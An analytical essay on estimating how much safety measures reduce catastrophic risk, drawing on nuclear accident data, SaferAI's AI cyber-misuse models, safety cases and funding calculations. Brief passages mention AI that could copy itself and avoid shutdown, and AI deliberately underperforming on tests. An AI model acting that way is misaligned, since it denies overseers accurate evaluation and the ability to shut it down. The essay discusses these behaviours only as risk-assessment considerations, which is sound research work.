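| Event | Calculated rate per reactor-year | Expected number | Observed number | Chance of at least the lower count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core damage, high end of the range | 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 1.5 | 3 to 5 | 8% to 19% |
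| Core damage, low end of the range | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 to 0.15 | 3 to 5 | 0.02% to 0.05% |
| Large release of radiation, high end of the range | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 to 0.15 | 2 to 4 | 0.5% to 1% |

The accident record is hard to reconcile with an average core-damage rate of 1 in 100,000 across the world's reactors, but it doesn't rule out 1 in 10,000. Three accidents are consistent with a true average of about 0.6 to 8.8 over the same period. Sornette and colleagues call the gap between estimates and outcomes worrying but warn against drawing broad conclusions from such small numbers.

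Safety analysts also object that the comparison is unfair. Many of their calculations cover a single reactor and only the accidents that begin inside it, which excludes a tsunami that disables several reactors at once. That is a reasonable defence, but this narrow scope limits what the calculations can show about a safety measure. *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, a study of events that could have led to accidents, attributes 95% of the risk to external factors. If that is right, a measure that halved the risk from internal failures would reduce the total by only 2.5%, even if the engineers' 50% estimate were exactly right.

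We can also look at what happened after major reactor safety reforms. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) covers 216 accidents and incidents at nuclear facilities from 1952 to 2014, of which 104 cost at least $20 million. The rate of these costly events fell substantially after Chernobyl and then stayed at around 0.003 per reactor per year, or a little over one a year worldwide. Sornette and colleagues used an older list of 99 events to estimate that the rate fell by roughly 70% after Chernobyl, and they thought new safety measures were the most likely reason.

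That 70% is probably the closest thing in any of these fields to an observed reduction from safety work, but it is only a before-and-after comparison. Accidents had been getting rarer since the 1970s, so some of the fall would presumably have happened without Chernobyl. How much is unknown, because no group of reactors went without reforms. However, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), an early version of the same team's analysis, finds that separate trends before and after Chernobyl fit the data better than one continuous decline. It estimates the rate since 1990 at 0.0034 with a standard error of 0.0006. An error of that size implies that the estimate is based on only about 30 events in 25 years.

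The reforms' effect on the size of accidents is much less clear. In the 2015 analysis, the median cost of an accident fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, but the most expensive accidents became far more extreme. Wheatley and colleagues conclude that reforms after Three Mile Island suppressed medium-sized accidents while the worst ones grew. Didier Sornette, who also worked on the 2015 analysis, and his colleagues had found no significant change in the distribution of costs using a shorter list of accidents.

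The claim about the worst accidents depends mainly on Chernobyl and Fukushima. The 2015 analysis compared 44 costly accidents before 1980 with 59 after. If severity were unrelated to date, the two worst accidents would both fall after 1980 about a third of the time. Because chance would often produce this pattern, it doesn't support the idea that reforms made extreme accidents worse, nor does it show that reforms made them rarer.

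Those two accidents also account for 84% of the damage in the 2016 data. A reform that prevented 70% of the other accidents but none like these two would have reduced the total damage by only 11%. Similarly, if AI companies show that a safeguard stops 70% of recorded misuse, experts might assume that it reduces catastrophic risk by 70%, even if the incidents it stops are not the kind that lead to catastrophe.

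Estimates for extreme accidents also change a lot as the data change. In 2015, with 174 events on their list, the team gave a 50% chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. With 216 events, they gave a 50% chance within 60 to 150 years. The 2017 version of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* says that Fukushima was too recent to measure the effect of the reforms that followed it.

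That could remain true for a long time. If reforms cut the number of $20 million accidents from one a year to 0.3 a year, a decade of records would usually be enough to detect the change. Accidents on the scale of Chernobyl and Fukushima have happened about once every 30 years. If reforms also cut their rate by 70%, it would take about 90 years without such an accident to rule out the old rate with 95% confidence. Even at the lower rate, the chance of going that long without one would be only 41%.

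## Models that build the reduction up from separate steps

Researchers can split a catastrophe into steps and calculate the overall risk from those steps, rather than ask experts for one number. Nuclear engineers do this for reactor accidents. An AI-assisted attack, for instance, requires someone to attempt it and several steps to succeed. To estimate how much a safety measure reduces the risk, researchers change the part of the model it affects and recalculate the total.

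In a hypothetical case, attackers can cause the same kind of disaster by two routes. Without further safeguards, it would happen ten times a century, six times by the first route and four by the second. A safeguard prevents 90% of the disasters on the first route, or 5.4 of the six, so the total falls to 4.6, a cut of 54%. But attackers who find one route blocked may try the other. If half of the blocked attempts move to the second route and succeed as often as they would have on the first without the safeguard, 2.7 of the 5.4 disasters still happen. The total is then 7.3, a cut of only 27%.

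In general, the relative reduction is

wb(1 − mk)

where w is the share of the risk on the guarded route, b is the share of that risk the safeguard blocks, m is the share of blocked attempts that move, and k is their success rate on the new route divided by their success rate on the old one. In the example, 0.6 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.5 × 1) = 0.27. If k were above 2, the safeguard would increase the risk, though only if attackers had been choosing the worse route.

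When a survey respondent says that a safeguard would halve a risk, readers can't tell from the answer whether the respondent allowed for attackers changing routes. In a step-by-step model, the analysts have to choose a value for m, and others can dispute it.

### One step of a cyberattack

SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, began with a single step of a cyberattack. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked how likely a criminal gang was to develop working malware once it had tricked its way into a large company's systems. Professional forecasters had put the chance at 25% without AI. The researchers then showed cybersecurity experts five hacking puzzles from a set called Cybench, which the fastest human teams had taken between seven minutes and five and a half hours to solve.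 For each puzzle, the experts estimated the gang's chance of success if that was the hardest one its AI could reliably solve.

The estimates rose to 30–35% for the AI models of the time and 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Only seven experts finished the exercise, and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question.

The remaining five had discussed the tasks in two separate groups, which came to different conclusions. For a puzzle that took the fastest team about four hours, the three members of one group gave final estimates of 55% to 60%, and the two members of the other both said 33%. The first group thought many gangs lack technical skill, so a capable AI would help them a lot. The second thought real malware development is much messier than solving a puzzle.

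This disagreement affects the value of a safeguard, even if both groups agree on how well it works. The experts had to assume that the gang could use the AI freely. Suppose protections deny that access to 90% of gangs, whose chance of success returns to 25%. On the first group's highest estimate, the average chance falls from 60% to

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 25% = 28.5%

which is a relative reduction of 53%. On the second group's estimate, it falls from 33% to 25.8%, a reduction of 22%. If the experts had given only those two reductions, they would have seemed to disagree about the protections.

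### Nine models of cybercrime

In Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, SaferAI extended the approach to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model calculates the expected yearly damage as

attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The researchers first choose scenarios, split each one into parts, and estimate the damage without AI from crime records, case studies and expert review. They then choose standard tests of AI ability (benchmarks) and ask experts how each part would change at different levels of performance. Finally, they combine the answers in a computer simulation, so that the total reflects the experts' uncertainty.

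The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of smaller steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) discusses how finely to split these steps. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test. But a model that lists the methods of getting into a network will miss some, which an expert estimating the step as a whole can allow for. Experts may also picture different methods for each narrow step, so that their combined estimates don't describe any attack that could really happen.

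To test whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, the researchers falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who challenged all three. That is encouraging, but he was only one reviewer, and a wrong number on a list is easier to notice than a route missing from it.

The nine models don't include safeguards or any new defences that potential victims might adopt. Murray and colleagues suggest modelling a safeguard by adding a factor for the chance that attackers get unrestricted access to the AI. They left this factor out because determined attackers could already get around the protections on leading AI models. The factor should apply only to the damage that AI adds, since criminals without AI would still do the baseline damage. It should also allow for attackers who switch to a less protected AI model, which is another case of the two-route problem.

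### Language models in place of experts

The cyber models need thousands of estimates, and qualified people are scarce. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine took part. These nine covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, which has ten parts to estimate at five levels of AI ability. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible numbers.

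On the ransomware scenario, which both panels estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Gaps like these grow when the estimates are multiplied, so if the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage per attack were each 70% lower, the total would be 37 times lower. The two panels' estimates of how much AI increases the total damage differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, perhaps because one language model played all of them.

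The models estimated more damage with the AI of late 2025 than without it in seven of the nine scenarios, and less in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts had argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they had also given narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, which lowers the average when the baseline includes a small chance of enormous damage.

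The same fault could make a useless safety measure look effective. For quantities, SaferAI calculates the average as (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest plausible value, m the best guess and b the highest plausible value. Suppose an analyst's values for the damage without a measure are $1 million, $10 million and $99 million, which average $23.3 million. If her values with the measure are $5 million, $10 million and $15 million, the average is $10 million. The measure appears to cut the expected damage by 57%, although her best guess hasn't changed.

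Other work gives no simple correction for simulated panels. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites an earlier study in which language models' ratings of scenarios correlated moderately with people's but tended to be higher, while SaferAI's simulated experts mostly gave lower numbers than people did. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, though they think the models can help people set priorities.

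### Disasters for insurers to price

SaferAI chose mostly attacks with a historical record, and its models omit the allowance that engineers often add for causes they haven't listed. If nobody switches routes, omitting one doesn't change the estimated absolute reduction but makes the relative reduction too large. In the two-route example, a third route with 2.5 disasters a century would lower the relative reduction from 54% to 43%. If half of the blocked attempts moved to a route the analysts had missed and succeeded there just as often, the model would still show a reduction of 5.4 disasters a century, twice the real one.

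*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find more routes to catastrophe. Its precedent is an American terrorism insurance programme under which insurers must estimate their losses from invented attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a stated date. For AI, one team would write similarly detailed accounts of disasters. Insurance underwriters, working separately from the writers, would estimate how likely each disaster was and how much it would cost. The organisers would publish the results and repeat the process with a new scenario.

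In their mathematical model, the expected yearly loss from a kind of disaster is λξ, where λ is its yearly rate and ξ is its average cost. Analysts who write no scenarios still think of some share π of these disasters, so they underestimate the loss by (1 − π)λξ. For example, if a disaster happens once in 50 years and costs $200 billion, the expected loss is $4 billion a year. If π is a quarter, the analysts underestimate that loss by $3 billion a year.

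This advantage depends on the underwriters' estimates. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check the cost of a disaster that hasn't happened, and they assume the errors average out to zero. If the underwriters share a mistaken belief about AI, adding scenarios won't correct it. In the terrorism exercise, underwriters also mainly estimate losses, which is probably easier than estimating the chance of an attack. A bombing at one street corner at one exact time has almost no chance of happening, so underwriters would have to decide which wider class of attacks it represents.

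Underwriters could still use a scenario to estimate a reduction in risk if it includes decisions that might have prevented the disaster. They could price it once as written and once with a safeguard in place. The difference in price would apply only to that scenario, and they would need a separate scenario for attackers who found another way around the safeguard.

### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute also splits up long-run forecasts, but to find near-term events that would change people's minds. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and turned their answers into 75 questions. A conditional tree links such questions to a distant outcome, in this case human extinction caused by AI by 2100. One question was whether revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, would double every two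 years from 2023 to 2030.

A good question combines a large possible change of mind with a reasonable chance that it will happen. Imagine a forecaster who puts the long-run risk at 4%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that evaluators will find some dangerous ability in AI by 2030. Her forecast would be 10% if they do and 2.5% if they don't. One measure of the question's value is how much she expects the answer to improve her Brier score:

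0.2 × 0.8 × (0.10 − 0.025)² = 0.0009

An event that would raise her forecast to 20% but has only a 1% chance of happening is worth less than a third as much, because she will probably learn very little.

The institute measured its questions' value using conditional forecasts from eight superforecasters. By this measure, the tree questions that resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. The measure shows how much the eight forecasters expected to change their minds, and the earlier virology test suggested that forecasters may change their minds less than they expect. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the questions to the public.

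The questions can also show what kind of evidence would settle a dispute. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a related project by the institute, one of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The sceptics mostly didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive, but a real demonstration would change their forecasts.

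Conditional trees don't estimate what a safeguard would achieve, because an event such as METR's finding is evidence of danger, not a cause of it. But a tree could help researchers choose which steps of a causal model to study. For example, they could ask forecasters how their estimates of a safeguard's effect would change if testers broke through it within a year.

*Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests another way to locate disagreement: putting your own probabilities into someone else's model. If two people get different totals from the same structure, they can compare their numbers one by one. This works only if they both accept the structure, because someone who thinks the two-route model lacks a third route can't express that by changing its numbers.

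### Confidence in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to put numbers on a small part of one, the claim that a developer would take an AI system offline within seven days of a new kind of cyberattack. For the claim to hold, monitoring had to detect the attack within a day, staff had to update the safety case within another five days, and the developer had to shut the system down within one more. These three steps and four supporting assumptions made up the seven parts of the argument.

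Barrett and colleagues gave the parts illustrative probabilities of 60% to 90%. Multiplying them, which assumes that the parts are independent, gives 17% confidence in the claim. A more cautious method adds up the doubt about each part and subtracts the total from 100%. Here the doubts add up to 150%, so this method gives no confidence in the claim. To reach 95% confidence by either method, every part would need a probability of about 99.3%. A case with 50 parts at 99.3% each would reach only about 70% by multiplication.

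With these methods, splitting an assumption into more steps can lower the result even when nothing about the system has changed. If an author is 90% sure of an assumption, then splits it into two steps and gives each 90%, her overall confidence falls to 81%. Barrett and colleagues note that more thorough cases tend to score lower for this reason. Analysts can raise the result by hand, but that adds another subjective judgement.

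A second argument for the same claim would help. If two independent arguments each have an 80% chance of being sound, the chance that at least one is sound is 96%. If there is a 10% chance of a shared flaw that would defeat both, and each argument's overall chance of being sound is still 80%, the chance that at least one is sound falls to 89%.

The numbers are more useful for deciding which doubt to investigate first. In Barrett and colleagues' example, resolving a doubt about the monitoring would raise overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while resolving one about the shutdown would raise it only to 20%. These gains are not reductions in risk, because finding a doubt groundless tells the developer more about the system but doesn't make it safer. Barrett and colleagues found the confidence figures hard to produce, but think the attempt leads to better safety cases.

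### Errors that multiply and errors that cancel

Treating steps as independent can badly distort a risk model. For example, an attack might have five steps, where half of the attackers are skilled and pass each step 90% of the time, and the other half pass each step 10% of the time. The average success rate across all attackers is 50% at each step, and multiplying the five averages gives 3%. The real success rate is about 30%, and nearly all the successes come from skilled attackers.

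The estimated effect of a safeguard can be even further off. If a safeguard stops every unskilled attacker at one step, the average success rate there falls from 50% to 45%, and the model gives a 10% reduction in risk. The real reduction is almost zero, because unskilled attackers hardly ever completed all five steps even without it.

SaferAI partly addresses this problem by asking experts for the chance of each step given success at the one before. In the example, the right answers would be 50% for the first step, 82% for the second and about 90% for the rest. To reach them, experts have to work out that anyone who passed the first step is probably skilled. Even if they do, the models treat the number of attackers as unrelated to the chance of success, though easier crimes presumably attract more criminals. Murray and colleagues also warn that if tests understate what AI can do, perhaps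 because the AI deliberately performs badly, all the models' risk estimates will be too low.

Ordinary estimation errors also compound. When a model multiplies nine numbers that are each typically off by a factor of 1.5, the product will typically be off by a factor of about 3.4 if the errors are independent, and about 38 if they all go in the same direction.

When there is only one route to catastrophe, errors in the baseline numbers affect the absolute reduction in risk but cancel out of the relative reduction. With several routes, the relative reduction also depends on how the risk is divided among them. If the guarded route accounts for 20% of the risk instead of 60%, the 54% cut in total risk becomes 18%.

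Some of the parts can be measured. A trial like Active Site's could test how a safeguard affects one step, and SaferAI hopes to register predictions before such trials. One of its models also predicts that the average ransomware gang will carry out substantially more attacks that both lock and steal data once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, a test built from real software flaws. Security companies could check this prediction, but even a clear rise would be hard to attribute to one level of AI ability, because AI keeps improving while the data come in.

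For a catastrophe with no past cases, researchers have little data on how the risk divides between routes or how many attackers would switch. Even if a trial showed that a safeguard blocks exactly 90% of attempts on the first route, the reduction in the two-route example could still be 54% or 27%.

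## Using estimated reductions to allocate safety effort

Even an accurate estimate of what a safety measure would achieve doesn't tell a funder what a grant would achieve. A foundation can't install a hotline between nuclear-armed states, for example. It can pay people to design one and argue for it, which makes the hotline somewhat more likely. The reduction in risk that the money buys is therefore

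baseline risk × relative reduction × increase in the chance of adoption

To compare projects of different sizes, the funder would divide this by the cost.

### What $500 million might buy

The nuclear survey is unusual in providing all three numbers. Williams and colleagues asked participants how likely governments were to adopt each of six policies, and how likely adoption would be if a nonprofit received $500 million to work toward it. This table shows the product of the medians for each of the two most popular policies.

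| Group and policy | Baseline | Relative reduction | Chance of adoption, without and with the money | Reduction bought (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: crisis network | 5% | 25% | 15%, 25% | 0.125 |
| Experts: failsafe reviews | 5% | 20% | 15%, 30% | 0.15 |
| Superforecasters: crisis network | 1% | 15% | 10%, 18% | 0.012 |
| Superforecasters: failsafe reviews | 1% | 10% | 7%, 10% | 0.003 |

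By the experts' estimates, funding failsafe reviews would reduce risk slightly more than funding the crisis network, whereas by the superforecasters' estimates, funding the network would reduce it four times as much as funding the reviews. The experts' estimated reduction is about 10 times the superforecasters' for the network and 50 times for the reviews. Their disagreement about the baseline risk accounts for a factor of five in both cases. For the reviews, another factor of five comes from the money's effect on governments, which the experts put at 15 percentage points and the superforecasters at 3. Better knowledge of nuclear weapons wouldn't settle that disagreement, because it is about politics.

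These products are only illustrative, because the median answers to different questions may come from different people. Williams and colleagues also published the median absolute reduction for each policy, and the median factor by which participants thought the money would multiply the chance of adoption. The experts' median factors were 1.4 for the network and 1.5 for the reviews, which would raise a 15% chance of adoption to 21% and 22.5% respectively. The experts' result depends on which medians we multiply.

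| Experts' medians used | Crisis network (points) | Failsafe reviews (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, relative reduction, both chances of adoption | 0.125 | 0.150 |
| Absolute reduction, both chances of adoption | 0.085 | 0.075 |
| Baseline, relative reduction, multiplying factor | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Absolute reduction, multiplying factor | 0.051 | 0.038 |

The reviews do better in the first row, equally well in the third and worse in the other two. To find out which policy is better according to the experts' own beliefs, researchers would have to multiply each expert's answers together before combining the results across experts.

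Participants also ranked the policies directly by where they would like the $500 million to go, after being told to consider all three factors. Both groups put the crisis network first. Its average rank among the nine policies each person saw was 2.9 for the experts and 2.4 for the superforecasters, compared with 3.5 and 3.3 for the reviews.

The participants do seem to have considered what money could change. The experts would slightly rather see governments ratify the nuclear test ban (average rank 4.3) than adopt a framework for assessing AI in nuclear command systems (4.6). For funding, they clearly preferred the AI framework (3.6) to the test ban (4.7). That fits their forecasts that the money would raise the framework's chance of adoption by 10 percentage points and the test ban's by only 3.5.

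Williams and colleagues nevertheless "caution against using these results to estimate the cost-effectiveness" of the policies. The survey asked about wars that kill more than 10 million people, but a nuclear war could kill many times that number, and preventing the worst wars probably accounts for much of the benefit of preventing nuclear war. A policy that mainly prevents the largest wars could therefore be more cost-effective than one that does more to reduce the chance of a war killing over 10 million people.

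### Why the best-looking option disappoints

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. The top option usually ranks first both because it is good and because its estimate happens to be too high.

Suppose ten measures all do nothing, and experts estimate the relative reduction in risk from each with a typical error (standard deviation) of 12 percentage points. The ten estimates will average about zero, but the highest will be about 18% on average. A funder who looks only at the highest estimate will therefore tend to think that measure removes nearly a fifth of the risk. Any general optimism, like that of forecasters about many of the treatments in randomised trials, would add to this overestimate.

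Smith and Winkler recommend pulling each estimate towards what one would have expected beforehand. If m is the average effect of measures of this kind, the corrected estimate is

m + w × (estimate − m), where w = 1 / (1 + (error spread / true spread)²)

The true spread is the standard deviation of the measures' real effects, and the error spread is the standard deviation of the errors in estimating them. Suppose one kind of safety measure removes 10% of a risk on average, with a true spread of 8 percentage points and an error spread of 12. The error spread is 1.5 times the true spread, so w is 1/(1 + 1.5²), or 0.31. If experts think a measure of this kind would remove 25% of the risk, the corrected estimate is 10 + 0.31 × 15, or about 15%.

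The correction can also change which measure ranks first. Suppose a second measure has an estimate of only 20%, but researchers have studied it more closely, so its error spread is 4 points. Its w is 0.8 and its corrected estimate is 18%, which puts it ahead of the first measure.

*The best cause will disappoint you*, a blog post by titotal, simulates the problem with 30 charitable projects. The true effects had a spread of 100 lives saved per million dollars, and the errors had a spread of 50. Over 10,000 runs, the median overestimate for the winning project was about 50 lives. In a second simulation, half of the projects were speculative, with errors four times as large but real effects no better on average. A speculative project had the highest estimate 93% of the time. Funding the non-speculative project with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as funding the overall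 winner, and applying the correction to all 30 projects saved even more.

That result depends on the true effects of both kinds of project being equally spread out. If the speculative projects' true effects were also four times as spread out, both kinds would have a w of 0.8 and we should trust their estimates equally. Some people think work on catastrophic risks is like this, with a few projects that matter enormously and many that achieve nothing. If so, it would be a mistake to discount an estimate heavily just because the project is speculative.

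For measures against catastrophe, nobody knows the average effect or either spread. In the example, changing the assumed average from 10% to 2% lowers the corrected estimate from 15% to 9%. Doubling the assumed true spread instead raises it to about 20%. As titotal notes, a correction based on guesses can introduce new errors. The charity evaluator GiveWell doesn't correct for the curse explicitly, and relies partly on scrutinising programmes closely. But it does multiply the estimated benefit of deworming children by 0.13, because most of the evidence comes from a single experiment. It also has a fund restricted to programmes that have been tested in many randomised trials. Someone trying to prevent a nuclear war can't limit themselves to measures tested that way.

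### Microdooms and the price of AI safety

Some people who work on AI safety measure its benefit in *microdooms*. One microdoom is a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably permanent. A percentage point is 10,000 microdooms. Others use basis points. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, or 100 microdooms.

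*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) estimates the cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point, using work done several years before publication. It divides the total cost of the AI safety community by the estimated reduction in risk the community has achieved. The estimate assumes that 300 to 10,000 people, each costing $70,000 to $150,000 a year for three to seven years, have together reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%. The result is $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, or $18,000 to $12.5 million per microdoom.

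Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how much the work reduced risk. If 1,000 people each cost $100,000 a year for five years, the total is $500 million. If they removed 2 percentage points of risk, each basis point cost $2.5 million, and if they removed 0.01 points, it cost $500 million. Better records of salaries and headcounts would hardly narrow the range. The calculation was supposed to help with the reduction in risk, but it requires an estimate of that reduction as an input.

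According to *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) gave $400 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026. By NunoSempere's cost estimates, $1 billion would reduce existential risk by between 0.008 and 5.6 percentage points.

Grant-makers mostly don't choose projects by estimating how much each would reduce risk. NunoSempere reports that evaluators more often rely on expert intuition, with an unstated bar for funding, and that the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports a lot of AI safety research, tends to spend about an hour on each grant. An hour is enough to judge whether an applicant's plan makes sense and whether they seem able to carry it out, but not to estimate a change in the chance of extinction. Since the formal estimates span a factor of 700, grant-makers may not be losing much by leaving them out.

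People often confuse estimates of what a basis point of risk reduction is worth with estimates of what it costs. NunoSempere compares this to headphones that are worth at least $6,000 to their owner, who can buy excellent ones for under $500. The owner can use the first figure to decide whether to buy headphones, but it would be a bad guide to which pair. Similarly, an Open Philanthropy figure of $20 billion per basis point seems to have been a threshold for preferring work on existential risk to global development. A funder who has already decided to work on existential risk wants the cheapest basis point available.

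The economist Charles Jones has made the best-known calculation of what reducing AI's existential risk is worth. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) summarises his conclusion as a case for the United States to spend 1% to 8% of its GDP every year on reducing that risk. The figures are high because lives are valuable. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. A reader of that summary asked how much risk each dollar removes. Any such calculation has to assume an answer, because if extra spending removed no risk, the right amount to spend would be zero however much people valued their lives.

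### The next dollar

NunoSempere's price is an average over all the field's past work, but a funder needs the price of additional work. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* describes a career calculator that allows for diminishing returns by assuming that each doubling of cumulative research effort cuts the risk by 5%. That figure comes from a forum comment that suggested 5% to 10%, and nobody has measured it. This assumption almost entirely determines whether the estimated reduction in the risk of catastrophe from the field's roughly 1,100 researchers is 0.03 percentage points or 3.

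Suppose the risk is now 10%, the field has done 5,000 researcher-years of work, and each doubling of that total cuts the remaining risk by 5%. Another 5,000 researcher-years would lower the risk to 9.5%, a reduction of 5,000 microdooms, or one per researcher-year. The next doubling would take 10,000 researcher-years and lower the risk to about 9%, or roughly half a microdoom per researcher-year. If the same rule had held since the first researcher-year, the work so far would have averaged nearly 18 microdooms per researcher-year. A funder who used that average to value the next 5,000 researcher-years would overestimate their effect about eighteenfold.

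The rule is unrealistically smooth. A doubling might achieve far more than 5% if it includes a new method for detecting deceptive AI, or almost nothing if it repeats familiar experiments. But returns will probably fall whenever funders choose the most promising projects first. NunoSempere thinks the Long-Term Future Fund's returns diminish steeply, and rejected the fund as a benchmark partly for that reason.

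Safety work can also increase the danger. Research that makes AI systems more reliable also makes them more useful, which may attract investment and bring dangerous capabilities closer. Suppose there is a 40% chance that such capabilities arrive within some period, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if they do, for a total risk of 8%. A research programme cuts the chance of catastrophe after arrival to 18% but raises the chance of arrival to 42%. The total risk falls to 7.56%, a reduction of 5.5% relative to the original risk. An expert who considered only how much safer the programme makes the systems would have estimated a 10% reduction. If the programme raised the chance of arrival above 44.4%, it would increase the total risk.

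NunoSempere raises a less direct version of this problem. Warning people that AI could be enormously powerful may have encouraged some of them to build it, and the rationality community, an online movement that took up AI risk early, was involved in the creation of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The field's total effect so far may have been negative, but NunoSempere's range of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion counts only the positive part of the community's effect.

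A funder could support only the kinds of research that seem least likely to do harm, or accept some chance of harm and lower its estimates accordingly. It could also conclude that drawing attention to AI's power does no further harm, since everyone already knows that AI is powerful. That seems right, but research that makes products work better continues to affect investment.

### The dispute over using risk probabilities in policy

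In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities at all. They consider three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past cases, but AI catastrophe has none. The second is to use a theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency changes with size, but nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and politics. The third is to rely on the forecaster's own judgement, but forecasters disagree widely. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

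They argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't help much, because it can't show whether the forecaster exaggerates very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who also knows them but never gives a forecast below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Showing that the first forecaster is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts from each with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score.

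Those numbers are so large mainly because the forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 150,000 would be enough with the logarithmic score. If those questions were also all about events with a true chance below 1%, about 1,500 would be enough. Researchers could conceivably collect that many, perhaps by asking about rare accidents in many countries and years. They would still have to assume that skill at forecasting dam failures carries over to AI, so the objection about past cases still applies even if the objection about measurement is weaker than it looks.

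Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic score penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, so a forecaster who is unsure across a wide range does best to report a number from its upper end. This scoring argument doesn't show that the estimates are too high. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2% should report the average, about 1%. That is a hundred times the lower figure, but it is near the middle of the range in percentage points and is the right number for calculating expected harm.

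Exaggerating a risk distorts comparisons with other risks more than it distorts comparisons between ways of reducing that risk. If everyone's baseline estimate of AI risk is ten times too high, the estimated absolute reduction from every AI safety measure will be about ten times too high, and the measures' ranking won't change. But AI will look ten times more important than it should compared with pandemics or nuclear war.

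Their main argument is about legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and that someone's guess at a probability isn't one. For example, they say a ban on openly releasing AI models would hurt companies and users who benefit from open models. They don't object to companies or other private decision-makers using forecasts, so a foundation can count microdooms without contradicting them. The dispute is mainly about regulation and public money.

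One reply is that governments can't avoid such numbers, because their decisions imply them. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and halve the risk of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the baseline risk is above

$10 billion / (0.5 × $10 trillion) = 0.2%

A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as if the risk were below 0.2%, even if no one mentions a probability. Officials therefore only have to decide whether the risk is above or below 0.2%, which is easier than estimating its exact size. This doesn't make a forecast of 5% any more trustworthy. If officials reject the rule for another reason, such as a belief that it violates people's rights, their decision implies nothing about the risk.

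In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who worked at Metaculus at the time, defends using such probabilities in policy. According to a summary posted under it, two of her reasons are that probabilities let the public track who has been right about AI progress and that they can be used alongside other tools, such as scenario planning.

People can also spot disagreements more easily when they use numbers instead of words. Williams and colleagues write that in 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the Bay of Pigs invasion a 30% chance of success but told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance". He reportedly took this to mean that it was likely to succeed. In a 2018 survey, people's interpretations of "a real possibility" ranged from 20% to 80%. Two officials who agree that AI catastrophe is a real possibility could therefore have probabilities in mind that differ by a factor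 of four without realising it.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that numbers fix this in practice. Lina Khan, then the head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. They consider that figure about a thousand times too high for an optimist. They think experts are turning vague fears into precise numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague fears. But the Khan example also partly supports giving numbers, since people could see how strange her use of "optimist" was only because she gave one.

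They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help on balance even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it's hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The reader added that policies should also help if the risk turns out to be high.

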